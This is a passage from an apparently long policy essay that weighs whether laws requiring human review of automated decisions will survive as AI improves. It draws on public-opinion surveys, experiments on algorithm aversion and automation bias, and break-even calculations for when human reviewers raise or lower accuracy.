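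Organised support may explain which scandals lead to laws. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. Doctors have long campaigned against insurers' denials. Both groups existed before the software and had members who stood to lose from it. Refused borrowers have no comparable organisation, which may be one reason US federal credit law still gives them no right to a human reviewer.

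Wider use probably makes scandals more common. Suppose each automated system has a 1% chance a year of a failure that makes national news. With 10 systems, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 systems, it is about 63%. If better software cut the risk per system to 0.1%, the chance with 100 systems would fall to about 10%. AI could therefore become much more reliable without making scandals rarer, if its use grew at the same pace.

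This would work against the familiarity theory, because campaigners would keep getting new cases as automated systems spread. But reporters may lose interest in failures that happen every week, as they have with most car crashes. Cigna's system was news partly because few patients knew that a doctor could reject their claim without opening the file. A similar discovery in 2030 might surprise fewer people, and forecasters could learn a good deal from whether it still prompted new bills.

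## Testing whether familiarity reduces the demand for a human

The familiarity theory is right only if people worry less about automated decisions as they encounter more of them, and legislators then relax the law. Researchers have tested the first step in experiments and surveys. Most of the results count against it, although few of the studies measured people's experience of being judged by software. There is less evidence about the second step.

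### Early experiments with forecasts and advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported the best-known experiments on exposure, five forecasting studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. One group watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. Another group made their own forecasts, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

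People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it was more accurate than they were. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had watched only the model rated their confidence in it at 2.49 on average, compared with 3.04 in the control group. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The same thing happened when people predicted which US states had the most airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In three of the four studies that varied what people saw before choosing, even those who had watched the model beat the human were clearly less likely to choose it.

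This is the opposite of what the familiarity theory predicts, but the exposure lasted only minutes, and people were told the right answer every time. Refused applicants rarely learn what the right answer was. The woman whose loan application failed because of a previous tenant's default knows she was refused, but she can't tell how often the software is right.

Other experiments found that people start out fairly trusting of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then let them guess again after advising them that it was 163 pounds. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people.

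The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had no experience with the model chose it more often than they chose the human. People may trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes.

Both papers also suggest that resistance is strongest among people whose judgement the software would replace. Participants in the 2015 studies seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. In the 2019 experiments, people who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Doctors, who have campaigned for human review of insurance denials and against AI prescribing, may therefore keep objecting even if their patients stop caring.

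### Choosing a tool and accepting a verdict

Participants in these experiments used software to earn a bonus or improve a guess. They could ignore it, and none of them had to accept a decision about themselves. Human review requirements mostly concern decisions that someone else imposes, and people can welcome software as an aid while resisting it as a way of making decisions about them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. It found that 63% considered general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT beneficial, and 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. At least 26% must therefore have held both views.

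People want some control even over tools they choose. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. According to YouGov, 72% of Britons say they would never trust AI to act for them without prior approval of each action. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, found average trust of 3.02 in agents working alone, 3.41 in human workers and 3.43 in teams of both. Its participants were often happy for AI to do much of the work if a person kept some of the responsibility.

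However, *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about them in a range of scenarios, especially when the algorithm had a practical advantage. *In Praise of Computation* found people about equally divided between the two. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number became more favourable to it, while a significant number did not change their views.

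These findings partly support the familiarity theory, because experience is one way to learn that software is quick or cheap. They also suggest that people would accept automation mainly because it benefits them. A borrower who gets money in seconds has a reason to like automated lending, but a borrower refused three times by the same software is just as familiar with it and has no such reason.

### What job seekers would trade for a human

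Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked them to choose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and what an applicant could do about it, to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

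| Change to the hiring system | Average rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human re-reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
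| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

An employer that cut wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% but removed the human decider would, on average, gain almost nothing in applicants' eyes.

The study also tested why people value an appeal. If they wanted it mainly to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were common. But its value differed by less than 5 percentage points between systems that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and systems that wrongly rejected 30%. The value of a human decider changed by more than that, so the evidence there was less clear, but it didn't support the error-correction explanation either. Much of the demand for appeals may therefore remain as software improves, which is consistent with applicants wanting respect as well as accuracy.

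That conclusion is most reliable within the range the researchers tested. If a system wrongly rejected only one applicant in a thousand, an appeal might seem pointless. The job seekers also gave up nothing by choosing a human, whereas with a real employer that choice might delay the reply by weeks.

Wang and colleagues measured the demand for a human but did not vary people's experience of automated hiring, so their study does not show whether that demand fades with familiarity. A better test would take people who apply for work often, such as agency staff bidding for shifts, and randomly assign them to have either software or a manager decide their applications for a year. If those assigned to software then cared less than the others about having a human decide, familiarity would be the likely reason.

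### Public opinion from 2021 to 2026

Repeated surveys cover longer periods than experiments. In the three countries below, concern rose as AI became more common.

| Country | Survey answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
| United States, under 30 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 31% (2021) | 55% (2026) |
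| Switzerland | Only a human should decide, average of seven decisions | 18% (early 2022) | 26% (mid-2023) |
| Switzerland | AI decision "not acceptable at all", average of seven decisions | 24% (early 2022) | 30% (mid-2023) |
| Britain, then UK | Laws and regulation would make me more comfortable with AI | 62% (2022) | 72% (2024) |
| Britain, then UK | Ways to appeal AI decisions would make me more comfortable | 59% (2022) | 65% (2024) |
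| Britain, then UK | Concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare | 44% (2022) | 59% (2024) |

The American figures come from a question the Pew Research Center asks every year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results back to 2021. Nearly all of the national rise in concern happened by 2023. Since then, the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52%, while use has grown quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 34% in 2025. The figure was 44% in 2026, after the question changed.

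Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Worry about jobs may be a large part of the reason, since the share of this group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. Pew's question about concern doesn't mention decisions about individuals, so someone worried about unemployment could give the same answer as someone worried about automated loan refusals.

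In the Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions about human control to about 1,500 people before ChatGPT appeared and to a similar number of other people afterwards. By the second round, 45% had at least tried ChatGPT. The share who wanted AI to decide with a human checking fell from 30% to 26%, while the share who wanted no AI at all rose by more. The share willing to leave decisions to AI alone was 8% in the first round and 7% in the second. Some support therefore shifted from human review to having a human do the whole job.

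*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in late 2022. The survey was later repeated, but the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes between the rounds mean little because the samples differ, partly because the second added Northern Ireland. Still, concern rose for at least five of the six uses of AI that appeared in both rounds, according to NatCen, the research organisation whose panel took part in the second.

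The increase for welfare is hard to attribute to experience. Only 18% of people in 2024 had heard of AI assessing eligibility for benefits, yet 59% were concerned about it, so at least 41% were concerned about something they hadn't heard of before the survey. Awareness doesn't reliably reduce concern either. Nine in ten people knew about both driverless cars and police facial recognition, but 75% were concerned about the cars and 39% about facial recognition.

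None of these surveys followed the same people over time, and many things besides use changed between rounds. In Switzerland, for example, AI's share of news coverage tripled. Familiarity could have reassured some people while news reports and fears about jobs alarmed a larger number. A calming effect therefore can't be ruled out, but if there was one, it was too weak to reduce overall concern over periods of 18 months to five years.

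### Why users and non-users differ

Some research finds that people who know more about AI accept it more readily. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which familiarity went with greater trust in automated decisions. But people who are already relaxed about AI may be the first to try it, so these findings don't show that everyone will relax once they have used it.

In this invented example, 60 of a town's 100 people are worried about AI, and nobody ever changes their mind. Between the two surveys, 20 of the worried people start using AI because their employers require it.

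| | Users who are worried | Non-users who are worried | Everyone who is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 60 of 100 |
| Second survey | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 60 of 100 |

In the first survey, using AI appears to greatly reduce worry. Comparing only the users in the two surveys suggests the opposite, that experience doubled their worry. Both conclusions are wrong, because the only change between the surveys was in who used AI.

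Real comparisons can also point either way. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over). Young people also face a different job market, so the age comparison doesn't prove that using AI causes worry, just as the earlier research doesn't prove that it reduces worry.

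### How far legislators follow opinion

Countries with similar trends in public opinion have changed their laws in different ways, which suggests that opinion does not determine the direction of the law. More people in Britain said in 2024 than in 2022 that laws would make them comfortable with AI, but Parliament loosened the rule on automated decisions in 2025. In the United States, where concern was also high, several states added human review requirements for insurance denials.

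Britain's reform matches public preferences in one respect. In the 2024 survey, 65% said that ways to appeal AI decisions would make them more comfortable, while 37% said humans rather than computers should make the decisions. Parliament kept the right to ask for a human and dropped the general ban on software deciding alone, so it preserved the more popular protection. The survey can't have caused that choice, because ministers had promised in 2022 to keep human review after most respondents to their consultation defended it. People who answer consultations are more interested in the subject than most of the public.

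Baumann and colleagues found a large rise in interventions about AI in the Swiss parliament, alongside the rise in news coverage. But interventions don't necessarily lead to laws, and members of parliament may have been responding to the news rather than to voters.

Broad support may also be too mild to have much effect. NatCen reports that about seven in ten Britons would feel more comfortable if laws governed AI, a view common across the political spectrum. Saying so in a survey takes little effort, and if supporters of every party agree, no party gains much by campaigning for such laws. Organised groups such as unions and doctors' associations then have more influence.

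Many people seem to expect legislators to ignore them. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. In the United States, the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2026.

The few cases available suggest that public opinion makes outright repeal difficult but leaves legislators free to change much else. If people became less worried, that might mainly make repeal easier.

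### When software stops being called AI

A requirement for human review can also come to cover fewer decisions without anyone's opinion changing. Once a technique is ordinary, people may stop calling it AI, and a law that regulates only AI may stop covering it. For example, a state might bar insurers from denying claims solely by AI. If an insurer says its program is standard claims software and the regulator agrees, patients lose the protection even though the legislature has not changed the law.

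The risk depends on how a law defines what it covers. The 2022 British survey described AI to respondents as performing "complex tasks commonly thought to require intelligence". That wording is reasonable for a survey but would be dangerous in a statute, because the law would stop covering a task once people no longer thought it required intelligence. The Swiss survey defined AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. A credit scorecard built from past borrowers' records would still fit that definition after 50 years of use.

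Europe's rule avoids the problem because it has referred to automation, rather than AI, since 1978. The EU's credit directive also refers to automation. Some American insurance laws are more vulnerable to it, including Alabama's ban on coverage decisions made solely by AI and Nebraska's rule about AI algorithms.

Exclusions for everyday tools carry a similar risk. The scorecard used to refuse the woman her loan had only three questions and would fit in a spreadsheet. If a law excluded all spreadsheets, a lender could escape it by putting the scorecard in one. California's privacy regulations prevent this by still covering spreadsheets that replace human decision-making. Forecasters should therefore check whether an exclusion depends on the type of tool or on what the tool does. An exclusion for calculators is harmless if it covers only arithmetic that a person then uses to reach a decision.

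It is less clear how quickly people stop calling things AI. The 2022 survey was designed to include routine uses that people might not think of as AI, such as smart speakers and targeted advertising. The Next Web (2026) reported that many Americans use products with AI features without identifying them as AI, but the percentages it gave, 37% for smartwatches and 35% for smart speakers, are Pew's figures for how many people own the devices. They don't show what the owners call them.

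Changes in what people call AI could also make surveys misleading. If people stop calling systems AI once they are comfortable with them, "AI" will always mean the newest and strangest systems, and concern about it could stay at 52% forever. Logg and colleagues suggest that most people trust weather forecasts from computer models because the models have been widely used for decades. A survey about AI might never detect that kind of acceptance. This is the best reason to think that general polls understate the effect of familiarity. Questions about named uses are less affected by changes in the label, but concern about those uses rose in Britain too.

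### Loans, job applications and prison release

Familiarity is most likely to reduce the demand for a human in routine lending. Credit scoring is old, and approved borrowers benefit from its speed. In the 2024 British survey, people still saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that assesses loan risk. Of those surveyed, 58% named speed and ease as an advantage and 44% expected less discrimination. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Such borrowers might accept a fast automated appeal.

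Even for loans, recent opinion has shifted toward more human involvement. On a scale from 1 for AI alone to 4 for a human alone, the average Swiss answer for loan decisions rose from 2.55 to 2.81 between 2022 and 2023. Lending was also the only one of the seven decisions in which AI became significantly less acceptable to Swiss men. Half a century of credit scoring may have calmed people, but not enough to prevent that rise. Familiarity probably makes people somewhat more willing to accept review on request for small loans, but there is little sign that they want to give up review itself.

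The demand for a human looks firmer in hiring and welfare decisions, which depend more on personal circumstances. In Britain, 60% of people worried that AI assessing welfare claims would fail to account for individual differences. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* reports that people in the UK are comfortable with AI improving traffic flow or helping to diagnose disease, but not with AI assessing benefits or marking exams without human oversight. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 57% of Americans considered automated résumé screening unacceptable. Repeating that question now would reveal more about the effect of familiarity than asking about AI in general.

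Familiarity is least likely to reduce the demand for a human where a mistake could take away someone's life or liberty. In 2023, about 40% of Swiss respondents wanted only humans involved in decisions such as releasing prisoners or ending a patient's therapy. Only about 3% would let AI end therapy without human oversight. Even if that share grew tenfold, most people would still want a person involved.

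## Testing whether review still improves decisions as AI improves

People may want a human to check automated decisions even if the checking does no good. Whether it does any good can be partly calculated, and the answer affects the forecast because evidence that reviewers make decisions worse would give legislators a stronger reason to drop the requirement for review than public indifference would.

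### The break-even error rate

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistake or spoil an output that was right. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review raises accuracy only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer changes a correct decision to a wrong one. The two sides are equal at the break-even error rate, e = f ÷ (d + f). If the machine's error rate is lower than that, review lowers accuracy.

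Suppose reviewers correct 40% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct outputs. Review then breaks even when the AI's error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.45, or about 11%. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | +4 points |
| 11% | 44 of 110 | 45 of 890 | About 0 |
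| 5% | 20 of 50 | 48 of 950 | −3 points |
| 2% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | −4 points |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good at their job. Those in the bottom row make decisions worse overall because they have few errors left to correct and many correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

The same comparison follows from the definition of synergy used in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026), which requires a person and a machine together to be more accurate than either alone. The paper also discusses "broken leg" cases, the psychologist Paul Meehl's term for cases where a person correctly spots that a generally reliable formula has gone wrong. The loan applicant with the stray default would be an example if the reviewer phoned her.

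The table assumes that all errors are equally serious, that a person reviews every case, and that d and f stay fixed as the machine improves. The answer can change if any of these assumptions is false.

### Grave errors and selected cases

If missing an error does w times as much harm as overturning a correct output, the break-even error rate falls to f ÷ (w × d + f). With the same reviewers and a machine that errs 2% of the time, review is worth having once w exceeds about 6. A missed tumour is easily six times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, so a hospital could reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy. The people who set w may disagree, however, because an insurer loses money when a reviewer overturns a correct denial, while the patient loses treatment when a reviewer misses a wrong one.

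Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose the machine flags 100 of 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and 14 of its 20 errors are among them. The flagged group's 14% error rate is above break-even, so reviewers would correct more errors (five or six) than they would introduce (about four). The gain is tiny, but reviewing all 1,000 decisions would have produced 41 more wrong outcomes than reviewing none.

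How much human review an AI system needs depends heavily on how well it identifies doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

A doubtful case is not worth reviewing if nothing the reviewer knows could change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proves a version of this. A loan officer might know that an applicant earns slightly more than the file shows, but this won't change the decision if the applicant is already far above the cut-off. The paper also recommends checking which groups lose human review when only some cases are selected for it, since a rule that looks efficient overall could remove review mostly from one group.

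Under review on request, the people affected choose which cases are reviewed, and they often know something the machine doesn't. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans won about 80% of their appeals against prior authorisation denials. Even if half of those reversals were mistaken, the error rate among appealed denials would be 40%, far above the break-even rate in the example. As AI improves, prior approval therefore stops improving decisions long before review on request does, though review on request doesn't help people who don't know they can appeal.

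### Experiments on people working with AI

Most researchers have measured the combined result of d and f, rather than each separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

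Two tasks in that analysis show the pattern. The AI was 73% accurate at both. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they evidently knew when to ignore it. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause. Most human review requirements instead have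 a person judge a finished output.

A recent medical study gives enough detail to estimate d and f. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear, nose and throat doctors to diagnose 100 images, first alone and three months later with software that was right on 95. Working alone, the three groups of doctors averaged between 54% and 79%. When they could see the software's answers, the doctors were right 90% of the time, which was much better than before but worse than the software alone.

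The doctors had 65 chances to correct the software, which got five images wrong, and the published counts imply that they took between 33 and 38 of them. They also gave a wrong diagnosis in about 100 of the 1,235 readings where the software was right. So d was 51–58% and f was about 8%, which means review would break even at a software error rate of 12–13%. The software's actual error rate was 5%, though it might be higher in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers excluded images on which two experts had disagreed.

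The doctors who deferred to the software most often were the most accurate when using it. When it contradicted their original diagnosis, senior residents adopted its answer 84% of the time and ended with 94% accuracy. Professors adopted it 66% of the time and ended with 90%, although they had been the most accurate group without the software. The median reading took three seconds with or without it.

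An older trial found a similar gap between the software's ability and how much it helped doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, let some doctors use GPT-4 on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those doctors scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

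Fairness matters in public administration as well as accuracy. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied workers who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. When they couldn't see an algorithm's score, their investigation rate was 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about other children. Disparities were smaller among workers who saw the score, and the researchers calculated that disparities by race, gender and income would have been larger if the algorithm had decided alone. Human review therefore improved fairness, even though human judgement alone had been less fair.

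### Automation bias

Automation bias lowers d, because a reviewer inclined to accept the machine's output will accept errors they would have avoided alone. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

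Training does not seem to keep doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those offered correct advice from ChatGPT scored 85% on average, and those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%. The doctors could ignore the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

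Some apparent automation bias is ordinary human error. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors interviewed simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 39% if they couldn't. The suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 percentage points of the 56%, and even that difference could be chance. Across all cases, doctors listed the correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it, and consultations with the AI took 11% longer.

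Other evidence suggests that people don't always defer to automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Many of the studies that found it paid online workers to judge things they knew little about. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found that risk scores had at most a modest effect on judges' decisions. It also cites a study in which the scores' influence fell over time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a hospital trial, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

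Laboratory results might therefore exaggerate the problem for professionals with something at stake. They might also understate it, because 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, and such frequent errors should be easier to notice than a good commercial system's rare ones.

Automation bias also lowers f, which makes review less harmful as well as less useful. If deferential reviewers corrected 4% of errors and spoiled 0.5% of correct outputs, the break-even error rate would still be 11%. With a machine that errs 2% of the time, review would lower accuracy by 0.4 points instead of 4. A reviewer who approves everything has no effect on accuracy and adds only time and expense.

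### How review weakens in practice

Reviewers can reach that state even if the rule never changes. Cigna's doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, are an extreme example, but several ordinary pressures push reviewers toward the same state.

Careful checking takes time. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 programmers supervised a coding agent that sometimes introduced an error its automatic tests didn't catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. An employer who halved the time per task might save money without noticing any change, because the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error.

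People also become less vigilant when things go well. The programmers caught half of the hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The sample is very small, but the result fits a wider finding, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If that holds here, d falls as the machine improves. With d at 10% and f still at 5%, break-even would rise from 11% to 33%.

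Paying reviewers for accuracy also becomes less effective as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every correct final decision, and careful checking would correct 40% of the AI's errors without introducing new ones. Per 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer would earn 80 extra bonuses if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but only eight if it is wrong 2% of the time. The bonus would have to be ten times as large to reward the same effort equally. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that reaches the same general conclusion. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, described by Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters who had a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations more blindly.

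Reviewers may also lose their skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it, and that people who face constant requests for approval learn to click yes. They recommend rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice at the underlying work. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence on lost skills is preliminary.

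The share of decisions that reviewers override is the obvious measure of whether review still helps, but it's easy to misread. Suppose reviewers override 40% of the machine's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. As the machine's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the override rate falls from 12% to about 6%, although the reviewers are as diligent as before. A low rate is also ambiguous. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual doctor's visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top diagnosis 61% of the time and one from its list 84% of the time. Without an independent check of the diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the clinicians deferred too much or too little.

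A better test is to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures d directly, and adding known correct cases would measure f. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known-wrong cases in training, and says that overriding the machine should not harm reviewers' careers where employers judge staff by how many cases they finish. Results from such tests, along with time per case, would help forecasters detect weakening in practice, but few organisations publish either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most empirical work on oversight still relies on artificial tasks.

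### The argument that better AI removes the case for review

The results so far support a serious argument against human review requirements:

1. AI will make fewer errors.
2. Reviewers will not improve at the same rate.
3. Review will therefore make decisions less accurate.
4. The purpose of requiring review is to make decisions more accurate.
5. The law should therefore stop requiring it.

AI will very probably make fewer errors of judgement, but errors in the data, such as the stray default, will remain unless lenders give the software a way to check for them.

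The claim about reviewers has good support. Better tools could raise d, but the results are mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while the 2026 one linked them to larger gains over people working alone. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a display that set out an agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Feedback may not help much either. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), doctors struggled to learn that an AI had classified patients wrongly, even though the results of treatment showed it.

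Whether human review lowers accuracy depends on which cases people review and how much each kind of error matters. Review is most likely to lower accuracy when people must approve large numbers of routine, low-stakes decisions before they take effect, and least likely when people review appeals.

The claim about purpose is the weakest. Catching errors is only one reason to require human review. Respect, responsibility and the ability to contest a decision are also reasons, and they don't depend on the machine's error rate. A legislator could accept every result in the ear study and still think a dismissed worker should be able to put her case to someone. The argument therefore justifies replacing some human approval before a decision with review on request, but not removing both.

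### Rare failures and repeated ones

Average accuracy can also hide the failures that people would most want a reviewer to catch. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the tasks into families of four close variants and ran each variant several times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each averaged only 86%.

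That second figure is higher than it would be if mistakes were random, because at 97% accuracy the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be about 61% (0.97¹⁶). So the failures must cluster in particular tasks. If the same is true of credit or benefits decisions, people in one unusual situation could be wrongly refused again and again even though the system's overall accuracy was high.

The benchmark doesn't show that people would do better. Human testers working with pen and paper were right 91% of the time on one variant from each family, and the researchers had chosen tasks that some earlier model got wrong. A person could still help by making mistakes on different cases from the AI. Campagner and colleagues conclude that people and AI together can outperform either alone, even with some automation bias, if their errors are sufficiently independent.

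A loan officer who misreads a form harms one applicant, but a fault in widely used software can harm thousands in the same way, so catching it is worth more. Suppose a fault would wrongly refuse 10,000 applicants and reviewers notice it in only 1% of the affected files. The chance that somebody has noticed it by the 300th file is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the lender then fixes the software, the remaining 9,700 applicants avoid a wrongful refusal, but the break-even formula counts the correction as a single case.

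This benefit depends on reviewers being able to see the problem and report it to someone. A clerk who sees only a name and a score would miss the problem in every file.

Greater use of AI can also increase the total number of errors even as accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half. Reviewing all the applications properly would take three times as many reviewers, so individual review becomes less affordable while errors become more important.

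### Green's objection and the proposed replacements

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these requirements can do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms even when reviewers can't provide it. Suppose a police force wants a face-matching system that is often wrong about one ethnic group. Critics might stop the purchase if the system acted alone, but it may go ahead if the force promises that an officer will confirm every match. The officer could then be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of catching.

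In a Slate article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green and a co-author extended the warning to "even 'meaningful' human involvement". In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola sees the same reliance on a human in current American policy, including the White House's national framework and new state bills.

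Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, instead of assuming they can. The public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead. Many agencies lack the staff and expertise to meet these requirements. If a legislature repealed human review before the replacement was in place, people might have neither safeguard.

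Audits are the most direct substitute for the error-catching part of review. If 1% of a lender's decisions were wrong, a thorough check of 300 random files would find at least one error about 95% of the time. At an hour per file, the audit would take 300 hours. Reviewing 100,000 files for one minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours and probably find less per file. An auditor can also compare groups of people, which nobody can do from a single file. But the audit doesn't help a wrongly refused applicant whose file isn't in the sample, unless the lender traces the fault and reopens similar cases.

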